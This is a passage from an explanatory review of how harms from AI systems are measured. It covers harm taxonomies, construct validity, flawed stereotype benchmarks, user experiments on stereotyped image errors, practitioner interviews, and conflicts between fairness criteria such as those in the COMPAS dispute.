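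The method of measurement doesn't determine the category of harm either. Katzman and colleagues sorted methods for measuring unfairness in image tagging (labelling the contents of pictures) into five groups, and each group could be used to measure all four types of representational harm in their scheme. A count of how often software tags female doctors as nurses could therefore support claims about several types of harm, and readers can't tell which one the author means unless the author says so. The choice matters in practice because reducing one type of harm can make another worse. For instance, a photo library could stop reifying gender by removing all gender tags, but people looking for pictures of women engineers might then find hardly any.

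### Vague accounts of harm

Researchers often skip most of this procedure. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and classified the harm each paper gave as its motivation and the harm its technique addressed. The motivation was vague or absent in 16% of the papers, and 32% had no apparent ethical reasoning, often because the authors were concerned only with system performance. Even papers with a clear motivation often didn't explain who would be harmed or how. One paper warned that discriminatory behaviour by a dialogue system would affect "the user experience", without saying which users or what would happen to them.

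The papers' motivations often didn't match their techniques. Thirty papers, or 21%, cited allocative harms as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. By contrast, 50 papers cited stereotyping and 58 proposed techniques for it. Many authors measured stereotypes in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and justified the work by supposing that the stereotypes would later distort the screening of job applications. In terms of the procedure above, they measured only the start of a mechanism and didn't check whether the stereotypes affected screening.

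Later reviews give little sign of improvement. Of the 155 papers that Ghosh and Wilson found without a definition of bias, 61 gave examples instead and 94 used a purely mathematical measure. These totals combine ten years of papers, so they can't show a trend. There is stronger evidence in the fact that only three papers explicitly referred to Blodgett and colleagues' advice when defining bias, although researchers had cited the 2020 survey more than 1,400 times by then. Others may have followed the advice without saying so.

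Bhandari's results look only partly better. Of 20 papers on cultural bias published in 2025, 75% defined bias concretely and 70% identified some general harm. But only 45% gave clear ethical reasons and only 35% gave a specific example of how the bias could hurt someone, while 60% named the people directly affected vaguely or not at all. The sample is small, and Bhandari was the only author. The standard also seems lenient, because the passage Bhandari quotes as a well-defined account of bias describes which interview transcripts a study analysed but doesn't say what would make the scores biased. At best, researchers on this one topic have become more willing to define bias but still say little about who it harms.

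### Testing the taxonomy on harms to disabled people

Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on English-language academic work and acknowledge that it reflects Western perspectives. Analyses of such harms have also concentrated on race and gender. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) is therefore a useful check. Wang and colleagues selected 76 publications, nearly all from 2019 to 2023, and found 175 instances of harm to disabled people. They assigned each instance to a sub-type, then grouped the instances into 48 patterns.

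The five main categories fit the examples well, and Wang and colleagues found instances of every original sub-type except environmental harm. In a clear case of economic loss, one person lost advertising income on a video and regained it by replacing the word "blindness" in the title. Loss of the service or its benefits was the most common sub-type, with 28 instances.

The sub-types needed more work. Wang and colleagues merged increased labour with loss of service, because the two differ mainly in severity. A disabled person may need extra effort to make a system work, or may find that no amount of effort is enough. They also added three patterns that the original list lacked:

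- Some users can't verify an output. A blind person may have no independent way to check an automatic description of a picture, and so has to depend on it.
- Organisations rush to adopt assistive technology. An employer might replace human sign language interpreters with cheap, inaccurate software, which gives the appearance of access while leaving deaf people worse off.
- Systems lend authority to the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a defect to cure and ignores the part that society plays.

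With these changes, the taxonomy grew from 20 sub-types to 22.

This is only a moderately strong test. The publications rarely used the taxonomy's terms, so the first author had to interpret each case, and the team chose not to seek agreement on the labels. The paper classifies some cases inconsistently. Its introduction lists the inability to verify an output as a quality-of-service harm, but its results section lists it as interpersonal. In another case, a deaf streamer lost her livestream after the platform misclassified one of her signs as an obscene gesture. The paper lists this kind of mistake as alienation in one place and as demeaning treatment in another, and the lost broadcast could also count as an allocative harm. The label matters less if the assessor has recorded who lost what and how, because that record stays the same under any label.

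The totals also do not show which harms are most common, because Wang and colleagues chose publications that focus on individual users' experiences. Interpersonal harms made up 61 of the 175 instances and allocative harms only about 10%, but users may notice some harms more easily than others. A user knows when a camera fails to recognise a wheelchair, but may never find out that a hiring system rejected an application because of a disability.

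### Whether a taxonomy narrows the search

A more general objection to any list of harms is that people look for what is on it and then stop. Shelby and colleagues concede that their taxonomy could limit practitioners' imagination and divert attention from other harms. They reply that working without a list is worse, because a team then depends on whatever its members happen to think of. They also describe the taxonomy as a flexible starting point that others should extend, and warn against using it to calculate how harmful a system is overall.

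The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the hard part to the user. The disability review somewhat supports it, since Wang and colleagues worked from the taxonomy and still noticed harms it lacked, but they were specialists looking for gaps. A product team with a launch date is more likely to treat the list as a form to fill in. The team could ask people affected by the system to describe their losses before anyone consults the categories, and keep a separate record of every loss that doesn't fit.

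## Checking that the measure tracks a harm people suffer

After describing a suspected harm, an assessor has to measure it. The most readily available measures usually describe the system, such as how many posts it removes or how often it mislabels a photograph. Researchers have seldom tested whether these numbers rise and fall with any harm people suffer.

### Construct validity

Researchers cannot observe stereotyping or the silencing of a group directly, as they can a person's height. Social scientists call something abstract like this a construct, and they infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea into research on algorithmic fairness. It argues that many of the harms discussed in that literature result directly from a mismatch between a construct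 and how it is measured.

They divide construct validity into seven parts. The table applies each part to an invented fairness measure. In this example, a platform wants to know how much it wrongly silences speakers of a dialect. To measure this, it takes the share of their innocent posts that its model removes and subtracts the equivalent share for other users. Its moderators decide which posts count as innocent.

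| Part | Question | The platform's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A steady gap of seven points does. A gap that jumped from seven points to zero and back within a fortnight would not |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It counts a deleted joke and a deleted funeral notice alike, and it misses people who have stopped posting |
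| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated? | The platform could compare it with a well-tested survey of how free users feel to speak |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | If the gap follows the number of complaints about each group's posts, it may partly reflect other users' hostility |
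| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | Speakers who lose more innocent posts should go on to post less |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | If silencing keeps people out of public debate, a wider gap should go with less debate in the dialect |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure? | A team under orders to close the gap could do it by removing more innocent posts by everyone else |

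Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the boundary between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurred, and some traditions merge the two. They also stress that validity is a matter of degree. This measure might be good enough for choosing which removals to review but too weak to support a public claim about how far the platform silences a community.

Convergent validity needs particular care because two measures can agree by sharing a fault. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of any other tool that relies on arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence that either tool predicts crime. The platform would have the same problem if it checked its gap against successful appeals and the same moderators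 decided the appeals.

The clearest real failure in the paper comes from American healthcare. Hospitals use predictive models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The models are meant to pick those with the greatest need for care, but many predict the cost of care instead. Cost depends on access as well as health, so using it to measure need weakens content validity. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, they found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would lead one to expect the reverse. This showed poor discriminant validity, because unequal access made the measure of need partly reflect race. They also found differences in health between Black and white patients with the same predicted costs, which undermines predictive validity. A developer who tested only how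 well the model predicted costs could have missed these problems.

A measure also has to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links validity to systematic errors and reliability to random ones. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Reliability is easier to check than validity because the assessor only has to repeat the measurement, but a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing.

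### The four steps of measurement

Many validity problems begin before anyone collects data. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, set out four steps for designing a measurement, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. Here they are for a photo app that writes captions automatically:

1. Contextualise: state the amount, the concept, the outputs and the population. The team wants to know the percentage of captions that stereotype women, among captions of pictures that Kenyan users take.
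2. Systematise: turn the broad concept into an explicit definition. A caption stereotypes a woman if it gives her a role or trait that the picture doesn't show and that people commonly attribute to women, even if the trait is flattering.
3. Operationalise: write the procedure. Three Kenyan annotators read each caption beside its picture, and a caption counts if two of them agree.
4. Apply: run the procedure on 2,000 captions and report the percentage.

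Machine learning researchers tend to leave out the second step. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that these researchers seem to "jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments". The omission is easy to overlook because the third and fourth steps still produce a number, but nobody can tell whether that number is right. If the photo app's team had never decided whether flattering traits count as stereotypes, two annotators could label "a caring nurse" differently without either being mistaken.

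Truong and colleagues show the effect on three published metrics designed to detect stereotypes in generated text. The first, from the paper *Marked Personas*, counts words that distinguish descriptions of one group from descriptions of a dominant group. The second, Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, changes one detail of a prompt, such as a person's occupation, and compares how positive the responses are. The third, Psycholinguistic Norms, looks up words in a list that psychologists have scored for emotions such as joy and fear.

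These metrics can easily give conflicting results. In one example, a model answering as a Black woman describes her "rich, melanin-infused skin". The first metric is designed to flag such language, which treats the woman's appearance as exotic. A sentiment score would probably not flag it, because the tone is warm. Which result is correct depends on whether admiring descriptions can be stereotypes, a question the second step should have settled.

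All three metrics also treat every difference between groups as unjustified. If a model writes about a miserable janitor and a relaxed office worker, the contrast may reflect contempt for janitors or the jobs' hours and pay. The case study relies on definitions and sample outputs, so it can't show how often the metrics give conflicting results in practice, but Truong's team cites earlier work in which benchmarks for the same bias gave contradictory results.

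### Faults in four stereotype benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring them. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) inspected four benchmarks meant to measure stereotyping in language software. The models of that time are obsolete, but anyone who writes test items can still repeat the benchmarks' faults.

Two of the benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, contain pairs of sentences, one meant to express a stereotype and the other to contradict it or express it less. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, and 50% is supposed to be ideal. WinoBias and Winogender instead test whether software links pronouns to occupations more accurately when the gender fits the stereotype.

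The paper takes its title from a StereoSet item labelled as a test for racial stereotypes. The item starts with a sentence about liking "Norweigan salmon", misspelled. The model then has to choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and drama performances and one who stars in the football team. It is hard to see what either choice would reveal, because the item names a fish instead of a group of people, treats nationality as race, and contains no recognisable stereotype about Norwegians.

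Other items fail in less obvious ways. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American horse rather than comparing people. In one StereoSet item, the choice is between a caring mother and a mean one. The harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which the item can't detect because it never mentions fathers. In another, the stereotype is that the children of Ethiopia need saving and the alternative is to kill them, so a model can look less biased if it prefers killing them.

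Four of the authors listed such faults and checked for them in a random sample of 100 items from each set, or in all 120 items for Winogender.

| Set of items | Free of all listed faults | Free of all but basic errors, such as typos |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
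| WinoBias, needing general knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The last column matters because typos are easy to fix. At least nine in ten StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items would still have a deeper problem after a careful copy-edit.

Faulty items can make a biased model look unbiased, as well as the reverse. Suppose 6 items in 100 are sound and a model prefers the stereotype in all 6. If it also happens to prefer the supposed stereotype in 44 of the 94 faulty items, its score is 50%, the benchmark's ideal.

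The percentages depend on a strict rule that one fault disqualifies an item. The people who wrote the list of faults also applied it, and another team might have been more lenient. But Blodgett and colleagues asked only whether each benchmark had a clear and consistent definition of stereotyping, not whether it used a particular one.

### What 791 measures cover

The review by Rismani and colleagues, the source of the chain from component to harm, covers 791 measures from 257 computing papers. The measures assess how well AI systems adhere to 11 ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of them, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, including dignity and responsibility, together made up about a tenth.

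Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% assess the model or its output. The review also sorted all 791 measures by the five categories of sociotechnical harm, and its figures show that some kinds of measure rarely involve a user.

| Category of harm | Measures | Share that examine how users interact with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | 104 | None |
| Allocative | 198 | 7.1% |
| Quality-of-service | 53 | 9.4% |
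| Interpersonal | 231 | 49.4% |
| Social system | 205 | 33.2% |

The first three categories cover 95.6% of the fairness measures. The gap is most serious for representational harm, which depends on what people come to believe or feel when they see an output. Counting stereotyped captions doesn't measure those beliefs or feelings. Measures of interpersonal harm involve users more often because many are questionnaires about trust or control.

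Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. The score may be a good indicator of a hazard, but using it to measure harm assumes that people read the completions and suffer from them, and that more offensive completions mean more suffering. These assumptions are plausible, but they would need to be checked.

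Only 26.9% of the measures have explicit criteria, which makes checking harder. A lack of follow-up adds to the difficulty. Many of these harms build up gradually, but only a few papers, all on energy use and carbon emissions, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

The review has little information on measures for newer systems because its database search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and the team stopped adding papers in February 2024. It included only peer-reviewed studies that proposed a measure for one of the 11 principles, and it searched mainly computing venues, while experiments on people often appear elsewhere. One example is the later political science study that assigned X users to different feeds for seven weeks and connected the content of a feed to changes in political opinion.

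The coding was also partly subjective. Two researchers independently coded the first 100 measures and agreed on an approach, then the lead author coded most of the rest. When a measure could fit several harms, the team followed the original paper's framing. Other coders could therefore arrive at different shares for each category. The finding that no harm was traced depends less on these choices, because it concerns whether a study exists, not how to label it.

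### Experiments with stereotyped errors

A more direct approach is to show people the errors and see how the errors affect them. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the disability review) does this for photo-search software that wrongly reports objects in pictures. The paper calls an error stereotype-reinforcing if, for instance, the software wrongly reports an oven in a picture of a woman. The same error in a picture of a man is stereotype-violating, and wrongly reporting a bowl is neutral.

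Study 1 tested whether people recognise the stereotypes that researchers assume. Eighty Americans, half of them women, looked at a list of 80 everyday objects from a standard image dataset and said whether each was stereotypically associated with women, men or neither. Only 13 objects struck most participants as stereotyped, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, such as carrots, traffic lights and keyboards. Earlier researchers had treated the link between keyboards and men as a bias worth correcting.

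Study 2 analysed the reasons participants gave. The most common type, at 45%, was descriptive, for example that women often carry handbags. Another 22% referred to a role, such as women doing the cooking. People who agreed that an object was stereotyped often disagreed about why. Some associated cats with women because of the "cat lady", and others because cats seem feminine. In 40% of the usable answers about why a stereotype was harmful, participants said that it discourages people from doing something, such as a man from cooking dinner. In 26%, they said that it prescribes what people must do.

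In the next study, 3a, the researchers looked for what they call pragmatic harm, a measurable change for the worse in people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the stereotyped group. They randomly assigned 600 people to see a page of image search results with reinforcing, violating or neutral errors. Participants imagined that the page came from their own phone and searched it for a particular photograph. They then estimated whether women or men use ovens more and who tends to be the homemaker, rated women's warmth and competence, and answered questions about sexist attitudes. They also tagged and captioned new pictures, a realistic test because online workers often produce the labels used to train such software. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted.

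Study 3b measured experiential harm, meaning negative feelings that people report. A hundred participants rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Study 4 repeated this with a larger dataset and 300 participants, who reported more specifically whether they felt upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how much more harmful people rated reinforcing errors than the alternative. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

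| Comparison | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3b, reinforcing against neutral | +0.62 | +1.06 | +0.18* |
| Study 3b, reinforcing against violating | +0.28* | +0.73 | −0.16* |
| Study 4, reinforcing against neutral | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Study 4, reinforcing against violating | −0.04* | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In the first experiment, only women rated reinforcing errors as more harmful than neutral ones. In the second, men did too, but less strongly. In the bottom row, women found reinforcing errors worse than violating ones while men found violating errors worse, so the overall average misleadingly shows almost no difference.

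The team then looked at whether the type of object could explain the ratings. For things that people wear, such as lipstick or a skirt, participants' ratings shifted towards the stereotype-violating error being worse, by 0.94 points among men and 0.69 among women. Men in particular were more upset when software wrongly detected lipstick on a man than on a woman. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a conclusion.

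### What the null result leaves open

The experiment found no change in beliefs, but participants saw one page of results once and answered questions straight afterwards. It therefore can't show what years of similar pages do, or whether small effects from search engines, advertisements and films add up. Wang and colleagues think long-term observational studies would be more likely to detect such harm, and they warn against citing their result as proof that the errors are harmless.

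The study could also easily have missed a small effect because of its sample size. If the 600 people were evenly divided, about 200 saw each kind of error. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance after correcting for many comparisons. A smaller shift might still matter across millions of users. The participants were all American men and women recruited online, and the study covered only gender stereotypes.

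Earlier experiments on image search did find changes in belief, though they were mostly modest. As Wang and colleagues summarise them, Matthew Kay and colleagues found in 2015 that search results accounted for about 7% of a person's opinion about the share of women in an occupation. In 2021 Danaë Metaxa and colleagues tested results in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the people shown were women, and participants' estimates rose by roughly 5% at each step, with great variation. The effect on how inclusive an occupation seemed was 0.146 on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.45, so it may have been zero. Interest in the occupation didn't change. *Online images amplify gender bias*, a 2024 study by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, covered a much larger range of social categories and measured psychological effects with tools such as the Implicit Association Test, which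 infers associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures.

These results are compatible with the null result. The earlier studies changed the proportion of women and men on a page, and Kay's and Metaxa's also asked about that proportion, which is the belief most likely to change. Wang's team used scattered errors and asked about broader attitudes. Prior beliefs may also leave little room for change. Most people have heard all their lives that women belong in the kitchen, so one more page of oven images may have little effect. Another experiment that the paper cites did find an effect on beliefs, using obscure occupations such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter), about which people have few preconceptions.

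A changed estimate, like a change in X users' political opinions, isn't a harm in itself. An assessor who relies on the search experiments still has to show that the estimate became less accurate or led to someone being treated worse.

### Whether to take reported harm at face value

A developer who minimised the total distress reported in Study 4 would put a high priority on keeping lipstick and skirts off pictures of men. Wang and colleagues suggest that men's reactions may come from anxiety about masculinity, which some psychologists regard as a status that men feel they must keep proving, or from hostility to transgender people. If so, the developer would be accommodating intolerance. The researchers conclude that developers should give such complaints less weight, and that nobody should treat self-reports as a direct measure of harm without asking who is reporting it and why.

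The argument is sound in principle, and Feinberg's distinction between hurts and harms supports it, because distress alone doesn't establish a setback to an interest. But the study did not measure participants' attitudes to masculinity or to transgender people, so the explanation for these ratings remains a guess. Women's ratings moved in the same direction, which anxiety about one's own manhood can't explain. Letting assessors discount distress whenever they disapprove of its likely motive is also dangerous, since people have long dismissed women's complaints in the same way. It would be safer to publish the ratings unadjusted, ask participants for their reasons, and separately justify any decision to weight some reports less than others.

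A good deal of the literature ignores feelings altogether, which is different from discounting reports. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all refer to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They argue that behaviour is only a symptom, and that the harm itself can lie in a change in how someone thinks or feels. In their example, a bank's algorithm labels an applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no money or opportunity, but may come away with a lower opinion of themselves.

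Chien and Danks point out that psychologists have tested scales for many such effects. For instance, the Social Phobia Inventory covers fear of other people's judgement, and the Perceived Cohesion Scale covers belonging to a group. These scales are hard to use on a live platform. A survey after every interaction would annoy users, and those who answered might not be typical. Many scales also need recalibrating for different cultures and periods. In addition, a scale for low self-esteem doesn't measure the anxiety or depression that may follow from it. Chien and Danks expect that platforms will often have to infer inner changes from behaviour, and they call for research to validate such indirect measures.

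The photo search experiments lend them some support. A study that recorded only how people tagged and captioned pictures would have found no difference, while the ratings of personal harm differed clearly. But these ratings have a weakness too, because participants in Study 3b judged kinds of errors the researchers presented, and the question included the word "harmful". That is closer to asking for an opinion about an error than to observing how someone reacts when they find it among their own photographs.

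### Why practitioners don't use published instruments

People who test systems for representational harm inside companies face these problems under time pressure. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 of them between June and August 2024 for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). All worked on systems based on large language models, such as chatbots and search engines, or on moderation tools for those systems. They knew of many published datasets, benchmarks and tools, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two participants used any one of these instruments. Every participant had decided against using at least one because it was not good enough or did not suit their needs.

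Validity was one of the two main reasons. One participant examined a dataset for gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of the samples merely contained gender keywords. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense, which made the rest hard to trust. Half of the participants were uneasy about using any public test data, because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

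The other main reason was that instruments were too general. A list of racial stereotypes from across the internet may have little to do with what a workplace assistant is likely to write, and representational harm depends heavily on culture. Participants also struggled to interpret the results. One described getting a number and then having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to reduce. Reliability hardly influenced their choices. Harvey's team suspects this was because most instruments had already failed on other grounds before anyone thought to repeat a measurement.

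Workplace constraints could prevent people from using even a good instrument. Some companies wouldn't allow confidential customer data into outside tools, and some datasets had unsuitable licences. One participant's organisation wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, and nobody knew how to reduce a large benchmark to 30 such cases. An earlier version of the study, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), reports that two of the 12 participants saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harm than other kinds. Some participants said that colleagues thought openly demeaning output was too rare to be worth measuring.

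These interviews identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. The researchers emailed 73 strangers and interviewed only one of them, so most participants came through contacts, social media and referrals. People with complaints were probably more willing to talk. The interviewers also asked about a prepared list of possible problems, which may have prompted some of the answers.

Many participants responded by building their own tests, often from confidential data. These tests may suit the product better, but outsiders can't inspect the definition of harm behind them. Harvey and colleagues would like researchers to publish the definition of the concept separately from the test items, along with typical scores on known datasets for comparison. A company could then keep the definition and replace the items with its own. It would have to check validity again, because a test that works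 for one product and country may not work for another.

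## Choosing a fairness criterion to match the harm

An assessor with a sound measure still has to decide which statistics should be equal across groups. Several look reasonable, but in most real cases they can't all be equal across groups at once.

### What each criterion requires

In the moderation case, let G be the author's group. Y is 1 if a post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the model removes the post and 0 if it leaves it up. *Classification* reduces dozens of published criteria to three statements about variables like these, in which ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

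| Criterion | In symbols | In the moderation case |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ G | The model removes the same share of each group's posts |
| Separation | R ⊥ G, given Y | It removes the same share of each group's innocent posts, and the same share of each group's rule-breaking posts |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ G, given R | A removed post is equally likely to have broken the rules whoever wrote it, and so is a post left up |

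When independence fails, one group loses a larger share of its posts than another. In objecting, that group assumes that removal is a harm whatever the post said, and that all groups have an equal claim to keep their posts up. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers independence well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Independence also allows decisions to be made carelessly. A company could satisfy it by hiring carefully from one group and at random from another, as long as it hired both at the same rate. The poor results of the second group's hires would then count against later applicants from that group.

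Separation matters to authors who follow the rules but lose posts more often than rule-following authors in another group. They accept that breaking the rules is a good reason for removal, and they assume that someone has correctly labelled which posts break them. An assessor may need only half of this criterion: equal false positive rates across groups if the harm is wrongful removal, or equal true positive rates if the harm is abuse that stays up.

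Sufficiency matters to anyone who relies on the system's output. A moderator may find that flags are usually right for one group's posts and usually wrong for another's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a decision-maker in this position has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. The people who write the posts can also complain if removals of their group's posts are more often mistaken.

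For scores, a slightly stronger condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the posts that score 0.7 break the rules in every group. Ordinary training often produces approximate calibration, so requiring it may change little. Even perfectly calibrated scores can give groups different precision once the platform applies a threshold. Suppose the model removes 100 posts that score 0.9 and 100 that score 0.6 from group A, but 20 that score 0.9 and 100 that score 0.6 from group B. Precision is then 75% for A and 65% for B. According to *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), a single threshold for everyone typically satisfies none of the three criteria. Equal error rates at one threshold also don't guarantee equal rates at another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if a score can take infinitely many values, checking a finite number of thresholds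 can't establish independence or separation for the score as a whole.

Two other fairness criteria don't compare group averages. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar outcomes. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, traces it to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It fits the complaint of an author whose post was removed while a nearly identical one stayed up, but someone has to define "similar". Counterfactual fairness, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* credits to Matt Kusner and colleagues, means that the decision would have been the same if the author had belonged to another group. It addresses the harm of losing a post because of one's group. Testing for it requires a causal model, since a person who had grown up in another group might have written a different post.

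### The conflict in numbers

Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and the model has the same error rates for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent posts | 800 | 900 |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent posts removed | 80 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Removal rate | 24% | 17% |
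| Precision | 66.7% | 47.1% |

Separation holds exactly. Independence fails, and group A can complain that it loses a larger share of its posts. Sufficiency also fails, and group B can complain that more than half of the posts it loses are removed by mistake (90 of 170), compared with a third of group A's.

The base rates cause the conflict. In a group with base rate p, correct removals make up p × TPR of all posts, where TPR is the true positive rate. Mistaken removals make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. This gives precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV):

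PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

The number of mistaken removals for each correct one is therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR),

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A, the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. For group B to have the same precision and true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to be 1/9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%. The next table shows what each goal would require for group B if group A's results stay the same and B's true positive rate stays at 80%.

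| Goal | B's innocent posts removed | B's false positive rate | B's removal rate | B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false positive rate as A | 90 | 10% | 17% | 47.1% |
| Same precision as A | 40 | 4.4% | 12% | 66.7% |
| Same removal rate as A | 160 | 17.8% | 24% | 33.3% |

The last row is an odd kind of fairness, since the platform would achieve it by removing 70 more innocent posts by group B.

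Sufficiency requires equal precision and also an equal rate of rule-breaking among the posts left up. Of A's remaining posts, 5.3% break the rules (40 of 760). To match both that rate and A's precision, the model would have to remove only about 77 of B's posts, 51 rule-breaking and 26 innocent. Nearly half of B's rule-breaking posts would then stay up, compared with a fifth of A's.

### What the impossibility results prove

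Chouldechova derived this identity, using the false negative rate in place of the true positive rate. It implies that if base rates differ between groups, a classifier with equal precision for each group can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups together with two balance conditions: people who truly have the predicted property should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reason is short. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate. If rule-breaking posts score x on average and innocent posts score y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so

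y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If x is 0.6 in both groups, then y, the average for innocent posts, is 0.10 in group A and 0.044 in group B. The two values of y can match only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem covers human judges as well as algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the conditions nearly hold, base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect. The size of the conflict therefore matters. If 19% of group B's posts broke the rules instead of 10%, equal error rates would give a precision of 65.2% for B, close enough to A's 66.7% that few people would object.

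When base rates differ, independence and sufficiency can't both hold. Independence and separation can't either if the outcome is yes-or-no and the score is at all informative, though they can sometimes coexist when there are more than two outcomes. Grazioso and colleagues showed that separation and sufficiency also conflict in systems with several labels, such as a model that sorts posts into spam, abuse and acceptable. Their proof applies as long as the model gives at least one label to some posts of every true type and to some posts from a group whose mix of types differs from the average.

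### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of the argument over the reoffending tool COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both races. Anthony Flores and colleagues added that the scores were calibrated.

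Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both sides' figures broadly right. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. By the identity above, if precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was higher, largely because the tool identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white ones.

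She then considered keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, which would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who later reoffended. She suggested that it may be better, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision and equalise the error rates, for example by using a different threshold for each group.

Chouldechova's argument for considering error rates depends on what courts do with the label. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence and the false positive rate is 20 points higher for one group, then members of that group who would not reoffend serve 2.4 months more on average than their counterparts in the other group. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, and a false positive may do no harm in that case. The error rates also depend on arrest records, which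 have large gaps. In the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the comparison between groups is unreliable.

### Fair Equality of Chances

The proofs show that an assessor has to choose a criterion, but they don't show which one to choose. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) connects the choice to equality of opportunity, the idea that people's prospects should depend on what they can be held responsible for and not on the circumstances of their birth. The paper shows that each standard criterion follows from this idea combined with a particular assumption about what people deserve. On this reading, the impossibility results are conflicts between moral assumptions.

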